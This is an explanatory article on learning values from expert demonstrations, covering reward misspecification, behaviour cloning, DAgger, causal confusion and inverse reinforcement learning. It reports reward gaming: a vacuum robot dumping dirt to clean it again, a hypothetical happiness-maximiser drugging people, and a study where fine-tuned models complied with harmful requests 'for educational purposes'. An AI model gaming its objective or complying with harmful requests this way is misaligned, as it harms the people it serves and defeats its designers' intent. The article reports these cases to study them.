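# Learning values from expert demonstrations, and the place of clustered local-policy models

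## What does it mean to learn what an expert wants from what the expert does?

Value learning means having an AI system infer human values from evidence, instead of having programmers write them down in advance. Behaviour is the most obvious evidence, and it is plentiful. A system watches a person drive a car or stack a shelf, and tries to learn either how to do the same thing or what the person wanted. Researchers call the person the expert and the record of their behaviour a demonstration: a sequence of situations, with or without the actions the person took in them. An expert is simply whoever supplies the behaviour, even if that behaviour may be far from ideal. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, note that the term is slightly misleading when the purpose is to detect faults or fraud.

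People infer what others want from what they do every day. Someone who walks past the water cooler and stops at the coffee machine probably wants coffee. Psychologists call the ability to make such inferences theory of mind. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) likens it to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring from behaviour a reward that would explain it.

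### Why programmers cannot simply state the goal

The usual way to build an AI system is to define an objective and have the machine find the actions that best achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this the standard model. He grants that it may suit puzzles and games, where the rules define winning, but argues that people have very little chance of stating their real-world objectives completely and correctly.

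In a textbook example by Russell and Peter Norvig, a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat the example in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and fix the goal by asking for a clean floor instead. They doubt that anyone can do the same for a system that acts across many domains. They use law as an example, since nobody can yet turn a whole body of law into a utility function. Even a literal translation would work badly, because legislators expect people with shared background values to interpret the text case by case.

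Driving is a much narrower task, but a driver still has to weigh speed against safety, and Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it may be difficult to write down exactly how to make such trade-offs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the same difficulty as the motive for IRL and links it to the growing complexity of the tasks people give AI systems.

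*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why starting with a rough goal and patching it is unlikely to work. Suppose a designer tells a very capable system to bring about as many signs of human happiness as possible, as counted by a simple program that recognises facial expressions and tones of voice. The system can score highest by building huge numbers of animatronic figures that look happy. If the designer then insists on real humans, drugging them becomes the best option. If the designer forbids drugs, the system can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. After each ban, the system maximises the same count by the best method still allowed. The goal leaves out most of the things people care about, and an optimiser will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.

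Soares also gives a real example, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the printed circuit tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines. The people who framed the task had never considered the tracks relevant.

### Early statements of the problem

A system might learn a goal that nobody can write down. Soares compares this with recognising cats in a video, where no one can write out a criterion by hand but people can train a recogniser on examples.

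The idea of learning a reward from behaviour is older than its use in AI safety. Russell introduced IRL in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* mentions two uses, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising, and neither concerns safety. In a November 2014 comment quoted by FHI (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford), Russell warned that a machine's utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down".

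He combined the two ideas in an essay for the website Edge. He wrote that AI had followed economics and operations research in treating the utility function as specified from outside, and that IRL was one possible way to learn it. His example was a domestic robot that learns something about when coffee is desirable by watching its owner make it in the morning. The robot learns what its owner wants so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself.

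*New report* (2015), a notice of 29 January from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced Soares's paper as the last of six on the institute's research agenda. Soares adds that a system clever enough to understand what people intended would not necessarily act on it. For example, humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The designer therefore has to make the system pursue the values as well as learn them.

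Soares considers two ways a system could learn values. People could label outcomes as good or bad and train the system on the labels, or the system could model its operator and extract the operator's preferences from the model. He places IRL in the second group, but thinks the existing versions are insufficient because observations alone may not capture what a person prefers.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the simplest plan, in which a robot observes human behaviour, learns the human's reward function and then behaves according to it. The paper instead proposes a cooperative game in which the robot is rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues still cite Soares for the name of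 the problem, and they know of no proposal that addresses it as a whole.

### Basic definitions

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. Its parts are:

- a state, s: the situation at one moment, with everything that matters for what can happen next;
- an action, a: one of the things the agent can do;
- a transition model, T(s′ | s, a): the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
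- a policy, π(a | s): a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a reward function, R(s): a number for each state (in some versions, for each state and action);
- a discount factor, γ: a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full amount.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and a discount factor and searches for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the expert's behaviour.

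One more quantity follows from the others. The value function, V(s), is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its policy. It equals the reward in the present state plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The two sums average over the actions the agent might choose and the states it might then reach. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the best long-run prospects. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show a useful simplification for rewards that depend only on the state. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it chooses, so finding the best action only requires comparing the expected values of the next states.

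### A corridor with a coffee machine

Suppose an expert moves along a corridor of six cells, with a coffee machine in cell 4. In each cell the expert can step left, step right or stay, and every step succeeds. The expert steps right in cells 1, 2 and 3, steps left in cells 5 and 6, and stays in cell 4. A demonstration that begins in cell 1 is the sequence of cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, and so on.

Suppose that the expert receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in cell 4 and nothing elsewhere, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Once in cell 4, the expert stays there, so V(4) = 1 + 0.9 × V(4), which gives V(4) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. From cell 3, the expert reaches cell 4 one step later, so V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Likewise, V(2) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and V(1) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. On the other side, cell 5 is one step from the coffee in cell 4 and cell 6 is two steps away, so V(5) = 9 and V(6) = 8.1.

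| Cell | Expert's action | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 7.29 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | stay | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | left | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | left | 0 | 8.1 |

The expert's policy is optimal for this reward. From cell 3, for example, a step left leads to a cell worth 8.1, staying leads to one worth 9 and a step right leads to one worth 10. In every other cell, too, the expert's action leads to the most valuable cell within reach.

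The last two columns of the table show why we must distinguish reward from value. Cell 3 has a reward of 0, and its value is 9 only because it is on the way to the coffee. Suppose a learner mistakes the value column for the reward, and someone locks a door between cells 3 and 4. The learner would go to the locked door and wait, treating that as nearly as good as coffee (9 against 10), although waiting there is worth nothing to the expert.

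*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this error formally. It supposes that a human judges states by their value function, while a standard reward-learning algorithm treats those judgements as reward. It proves for a small example that the learned reward leads to severely misaligned behaviour, and warns that even a slight mixture of value and reward can be enough to cause this.

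### Policy, reward and values

Someone who watches the expert in the corridor might hope to learn the expert's policy, reward function or values. These are different kinds of knowledge, and they support different predictions.

The policy is what the expert does. Here it is the column of actions in the table, which gives the expert's next step in each cell as long as the corridor stays the same. But suppose the door between cells 3 and 4 remains locked and builders open a passage from cell 1 to cell 6. A robot that starts in cell 3 with only the policy keeps walking right into the door.

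The reward function describes what the expert is aiming at in this task. A robot that has the reward, and knows about the door and the passage, can calculate a new policy that goes back through cells 2 and 1, through the passage to cell 6, and on to the coffee from the other side. The main attraction of learning a reward is that the aim can stay the same when the best way to reach it changes.

Values are what a person cares about, on reflection and across situations. The expert may go to the machine to stay alert for a patient, to meet a colleague, or out of a habit the expert would prefer to lose, and a reward of 1 in cell 4 fits all three. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also distinguish rewards from values, observing that the rewards algorithms learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. They adopt a working definition of values as abstract concepts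 that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context. Their method starts with a list of the values that matter in a domain, then learns how to measure each value and how much weight each agent gives it. So far they have tried it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice on a road network.

The literature often conflates reward with values, partly because "value" has two meanings. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that in economics and AI the word is roughly a synonym for utility, meaning how desirable anything is, even a pizza. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. Russell means the technical sense, and prefers the term "preferences".

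Uses of IRL also differ in ambition. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes one use as learning the reward for a task from correct demonstrations of it, and another, far more general, as learning to represent human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. Success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, so a system has to predict the rest of what they value from a limited sample.

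### Models with and without aims

Šošić and colleagues divide methods for learning from demonstrations by whether they attribute aims to the expert. A sub-intentional model only predicts actions, using a learned policy. An intentional model is also meant to capture the expert's beliefs and intentions, for example as a reward function.

Intentional models are often thought to generalise better, because an intention is a compact description of a task. But if the modeller misreads the intention, the predictions for new situations fail too. There are often many ways to solve a task, so the modeller also needs prior knowledge of it to connect behaviour with intention. Many applications do not require inferring an intention. An engineer who wants to detect when a machine departs from its normal behaviour needs a good description of that behaviour, and may find that no simple reward explains what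 a faulty machine does. Šošić and colleagues leave open which kind of model is better in general. In the corridor, a sub-intentional model is enough to predict the expert until the builders change the layout.

Imitation learning belongs at the sub-intentional end of the scale because it learns a policy from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a program to predict the expert's action from the state. IRL belongs at the intentional end, and it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's reward leads to the expert's choices, to infer a reward from actions. A clustered local-policy model divides the states into regions and infers one distribution over actions for each region. In the corridor, it could cover cells 1 to 3 with the single rule "walk right". Šošić and colleagues, who built a model of this kind, call it a hybrid because it contains no reward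 function but groups the states in a way that reflects the structure of the task.

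## How do imitation methods copy an expert?

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to train programs to label photographs. Researchers have used behaviour cloning since 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The best-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained on human demonstrations in 1988 to drive a van.

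### Behaviour cloning as an algorithm

The data are n demonstrations of H steps each, with the expert's actions included. H is the horizon. The designer chooses a policy class Π, for example all the policies that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Training then looks for the policy in that class that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

π̂ = arg max over π in Π of Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

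Here sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the state and action at step t of demonstration i. Maximising this sum minimises its negative, the log loss, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to an action the expert took. The formula contains no reward and no transition model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures success by how close the clone comes to the expert on a reward the learner never sees.

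With only a few states, the solution can be found by counting. In each state, the cloned policy gives each action a probability equal to the share of visits on which the expert took it. If every demonstration in the coffee corridor begins in cell 1, the clone learns to step right in cells 1 to 3 and to stay in cell 4. Cells 5 and 6 then never appear in the data, so every rule for them fits equally well.

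### Why small errors compound

Suppose the clone occasionally steps right in cell 4 by mistake. This puts it in cell 5, where it has no examples to go by. It may step right again into cell 6 and stay there for the rest of the run. Pomerleau noticed the same problem with ALVINN. A human driver never strays far from the path, so the network gets no examples of how to get back to it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the expected total costs satisfy

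cost(clone) ≤ cost(expert) + H²ε

The square comes from the worst case. Since ε is an average over H steps, all the error may fall on the first step, where the clone goes wrong with probability Hε. If it can never recover, it loses up to 1 at each of the H steps, so the expected extra loss is up to Hε × H = H²ε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this comes to 100² × 0.01 = 100, as bad as failing at every step. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected extra loss would be Hε = 1.

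Some problems reach the quadratic bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Many problems are milder. In an example by Kääriäinen that they cite, a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. For the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes, which is still far more than 1.

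### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, handing control gradually from the expert to the learner. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell simplified it into DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the right action.
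4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In the corridor, the clone enters cell 5 by mistake, the expert labels that cell "left", and the next policy is trained on this example of how to get back.

The error rate ε now refers to the states that the learner reaches, and the extra cost is at most uHε. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when the expert can easily correct the mistake, for example by steering back after a car drifts towards the verge. If u is 1, the example above gives an extra cost of 1 instead of 100. But if the mistake can't be corrected, as when the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic in H again.

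Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, and an expert must be available throughout, which isn't always possible. De Haan and colleagues observe that people may be unwilling to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

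### When cloning copes with long tasks

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the case is weaker than it looked. They asked how many demonstrations a clone needs, and proved that with log loss the answer need not depend on the horizon at all. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall in reward is at most

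8B · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where B is the most reward that a whole run can bring and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same states, so the chance of a disagreement during the run is the same whichever is in control. The clone can therefore lose at most B times that chance. Log loss keeps this chance small because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of all the actions in the run.

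This does not contradict the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A clone with independent errors on 1% of steps differs from the expert at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs, so it is still a poor copy by the new measure.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The policy class has to contain the expert's policy.
- The policy has to use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon.
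- The total reward has to stay within a fixed range. If each step can bring a reward of 1, then B = H and the shortfall grows linearly.
- The expert has to be deterministic for the fast rate. With a random expert the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, and if reward accrues at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

Under the first two conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better in every case. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for instance when the policy class is too simple to contain the expert's policy.

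They tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game Beamrider, and lengthening the task did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so the policy class was guaranteed to contain the expert, which is impossible to guarantee with a human expert.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out on their own. The system being controlled could be either of two, which cannot be identified from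 the data, and a smooth policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also finds the log-loss result ill-suited to continuous control.

The walking figure also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the growth in the constructed cases is possible but not universal. Simchowitz and colleagues list several ways to avoid it: committing to several actions at a time, using policies with more complex randomness, or collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. They also prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can avoid exponential error from demonstrations alone.

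### Causal confusion

A clone can also predict the expert almost perfectly for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues describe a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard. In the recordings, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't start braking. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

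This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. More information makes the clone worse, and the usual test on unseen demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the light predicts the expert's actions just as well there. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the video game Pong by adding a small symbol for the previous action to the screen. The clone that saw the symbol predicted unseen expert actions better but scored lower in play.

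They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' driving results from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted unseen demonstrations better than one without. But when driving, it averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for the policy without that access, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The previous action is so often the cause of this error that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives this form its own name, the copycat problem.

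De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the input features, then search for the subset that contains the true causes. To find it, they either ask an expert to label the states on which the candidate policies disagree most, or run the candidates in the environment and choose the one that earns the highest reward. The second option needs a reward signal, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. *GABRIL* (2025) instead records where human demonstrators look, and uses their gaze during training to steer the policy towards the features that matter.

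### When the expert knows more than the learner

In causal confusion, the true cause of the expert's actions is somewhere in the learner's input, but in other cases it is missing. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of a driver who obeys a speed limit that the learner cannot see. The recordings show fast and slow driving in what look like identical situations, so the learner cannot work out which to choose, however much data it has. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a criterion for deciding whether imitation is feasible in such a case, based on a diagram of what causes what. They show that even when the criterion is not met, detailed knowledge of the expert's trajectories may still make imitation possible.

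The history of a run can help if the hidden fact leaves traces in it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of factors hidden from the learner. Some are visible to the expert, and the learner may be able to infer them from the history. Others are hidden from the expert too and only add misleading noise to the demonstrations.

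But using history is risky, because part of the history is the learner's own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. To avoid this, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize is. It can still learn from what it finds in the box. A language model can make the same mistake when it invents a statement and then treats it as evidence.

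In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a longer version with five levers, one of them correct. The expert knew which lever was correct, but the learner got only noisy feedback after each pull. At some noise levels, cloning produced a policy that chose a lever at random and pulled it for all 2,000 steps, whatever the feedback, so it was right in only one run out of five. Engineers have seen self-driving systems repeat their own steering, braking and acceleration in the same way.

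Methods that train on the learner's own behaviour matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. They include interactive methods, such as DAgger, and adversarial imitation, in which the learner practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's.

### Fine-tuning language models on demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is also a standard step in training language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, the model is a policy. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training this policy on examples of good answers by minimising cross-entropy. Cross-entropy on written examples is the log loss of behaviour cloning. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), developers of research agents commonly use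 supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. Human demonstrations are expensive to collect, so a stronger model often acts as the expert and writes them.

Tokens are discrete and the model uses the same parameters at every step, and both conditions favour cloning. It is still unclear how much of what the model learns carries over to tasks outside the demonstrations. In 2025 Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning generalises better. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which reports their result, also found that reinforcement learning worked better for translating legal texts. The results were more mixed in an experiment on the robot model OpenVLA, reported in *Physical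 AI* (2026). Reinforcement learning coped better with changes in meaning and in how the robot had to carry out the task, but the two methods coped about equally well with changes in appearance.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the reported failures came from stopping training too early. They trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the models had improved at mathematics but gained little in other subjects, and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, most of those scores had risen above their starting point. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

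The model had seen no coding or science demonstrations, so it must have learned something more general. Ren and colleagues think it learned a way of working, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Worked solutions to a simple number game also raised the coding and science scores, to 43.8% and 53.0%. Poor demonstrations did harm, with one set of mathematics solutions cutting the coding score to 20.4%. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the solutions, with little or no gain in accuracy.

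The same training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and they sometimes reasoned that the answer was "for educational purposes". The training examples were about mathematics, so demonstrations can change behaviour they were not meant to address. The gains may be smaller with human demonstrations, since a stronger model wrote the training solutions and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

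### What a perfect copy still lacks

A clone that avoids all these problems and matches the expert's action probabilities in every state will do as well as the expert and no better. Log loss is lowest when the clone makes the expert's mistakes as often as the expert does. If the expert in the corridor stops in cell 2 one time in ten to check a phone, a perfect clone stops there just as often. An imperfect clone may beat its expert by luck, but the objective does not favour this.

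A perfect copy also doesn't specify what to do when the task changes, as with the robot at the locked door. If someone moves the coffee machine, the policy doesn't indicate whether to go to the machine's new location or keep going to cell 4, because an expert who went to cell 4 for the view from the window would have the same policy.

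## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward?

An IRL method usually needs a model of the environment as well as demonstrations, and even then many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. So besides a behavioural model, the method needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

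Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 assume that the expert always takes a best action. Stating this precisely requires one more quantity, Q(s, a). It is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, the expert's action has a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses them to describe the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

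In the corridor, the expert stays in cell 4 forever, so V(4) = 10 × R(4). From cell 3 the expert moves to cell 4, so V(3) = R(3) + 9 × R(4). Staying in cell 4 is at least as good as stepping left if V(4) ≥ V(3), which simplifies to R(4) ≥ R(3). Similarly, R(4) ≥ R(5), and the other cells add similar conditions. A reward of 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere meets all these conditions, but so does a reward of 1 in cell 4, 0.5 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, or a reward of 0 everywhere.

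To choose among these, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the expert's action wins by the widest margin. They maximise

Σₛ [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

Scaling up the rewards would widen the margins indefinitely, so the algorithm also limits the size of each reward to Rmax. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the second term as a preference for sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. The designer sets the strength of this preference, λ, so the inferred reward depends partly on the designer's choice. With Rmax = 1 and λ = 2, the solution for the corridor is a reward of 1 in cell 4 and 0 in every other cell. A much smaller λ would add negative rewards in other cells, and a much larger one would bring back the zero reward.

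Two of the paper's three algorithms need the expert's complete policy. One finds a separate reward for each state, and the other finds a weighted sum of features, which also works when there are infinitely many states. The third uses sample runs instead. The Brown slides describe this approach as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng made the approach practical by pursuing an easier goal than recovering the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a driver, the features φ might include the car's lane and whether it has just hit another car, and the unknown weights w give the importance of each feature. They also assume that the expert tries to maximise this reward, but the expert need not succeed.

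The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

If every cell of the corridor has its own feature, an expert who starts in cell 1 has feature expectations of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29, 0 and 0. The expected total reward of a policy is w · μ(π). With a weight of 1 on cell 4 and 0 on the others, the expert's expected total reward is 7.29, the value of cell 1 in the earlier table.

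Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert without knowing what the expert is rewarded for. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
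3. If the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat these weights as the reward, compute the best policy for it, add that policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 guesses the expert's reward. Step 4 finds a policy that does well on that guess, so the next guess must be different for the expert to still outperform every policy on the list. When the algorithm stops, for any weights, including the true ones, at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the expert. A person can then inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Its expected reward is then also within ε of the expert's.

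Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of features. The number of demonstrations needed grows similarly with k. If the features don't quite capture the true reward, performance falls in proportion to the largest error.

The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. If the environment changes, as with the locked door, the last set of weights may therefore not produce a good new plan.

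They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Judged by eye, it reproduced every style, and most of the reward weights it inferred made sense. Collisions got a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the style in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible.

A second experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods to come close to the expert. Two of those methods learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region. With little data, they did better than copying the expert cell by cell, but they never matched the expert, however much data they had, because one rule per region was too crude.

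### Bayesian inference from noisy choices

Strict optimality leaves no room for mistakes. If the expert in the corridor once steps from cell 4 into cell 5 by accident, the only rewards that still fit are those that make the accident exactly as good as staying. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict conditions with probabilities. Their expert tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones:

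P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b))

Q* is the Q of the best policy for the reward R, and the sum is over all actions b available in the state. This model is called Boltzmann or softmax choice. The parameter α represents how reliable the expert is. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the expert comes closer to always choosing a best action.

Suppose a robot watches someone in cell 4 of the corridor and considers two explanations, a reward of 1 in cell 4 or a reward of 1 in cell 5. As before, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. If the goal is cell 4, staying brings 1 now and leaves the person in a cell worth 10, so Q* = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Stepping left or right also brings 1 now but leads to a cell worth 9, so Q* = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The table shows the Q* values for both goals.

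| Action in cell 4 | Q*, goal in cell 4 | Probability | Q*, goal in cell 5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 9.1 | 0.22 | 7.29 | 0.11 |
| stay | 10 | 0.55 | 8.1 | 0.26 |
| right | 9.1 | 0.22 | 9 | 0.63 |

By Bayes' theorem, an observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Staying has probability 0.5515 if the goal is cell 4 and 0.2561 if it is cell 5, so seeing it once multiplies the odds for cell 4 by about 2.15. Seeing it four times multiplies them by about 21.5. If the robot began with even odds, it now gives cell 4 a probability of about 96%. If it began by thinking cell 5 ten times as likely, the odds are now only about 2 to 1 in favour of cell 4.

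The robot learns very little from some behaviour. Cells 4 and 5 both lie to the right of cell 3, so a step right from cell 3 has probability 0.63 if the goal is cell 4 and 0.60 if it is cell 5. Observing that step changes the odds by a factor of only 1.05. The size of each update also depends on α. With α = 2, each observation of staying would multiply the odds by about 5.4 instead of 2.15, so a robot that overestimates the expert's reliability becomes confident too quickly.

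The full method considers every possible reward function instead of two. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each reward is before any observation. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero (such as a Laplacian) if most states probably carry no reward, and one with peaks at both ends of the range if a few states are likely to be goals. With a Laplacian prior and an expert whose policy is optimal and fully known, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns.

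The result is a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior. A robot needs one policy, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that it loses least on average by following the best policy for the mean of the posterior. They estimate this mean with a sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, which moves through the space of rewards in small random steps and accepts or rejects each step according to how probable the new reward is. Solving the planning problem from scratch at every step would be slow, so PolicyWalk keeps the current best policy and updates it only when the new reward makes another action better.

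They tested the Bayesian method on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, with two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. But sampling still takes a lot of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler with much simpler calculations at each step, which scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states.

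Noisy choice is also useful outside navigation. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* applies it to choosing a tactful phrase, for example when someone asks about a cake that deserves one star. The utility of each phrase has three parts: being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both. Bayesian inference estimates the weight of each part from the phrases a language model picks. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and the shift was larger than in people given the same instructions. The three parts came from an existing theory of polite speech, so only their weights had to be estimated from the data.

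### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with applying noisy choice one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, the road forks into route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Both actions at A are equally good, so route 3 gets a probability of 50%, while routes 1 and 2 get 25% each, even though a driver has no reason to prefer any of them. The predictions also change for the return trip, because the forks then come in a different order.

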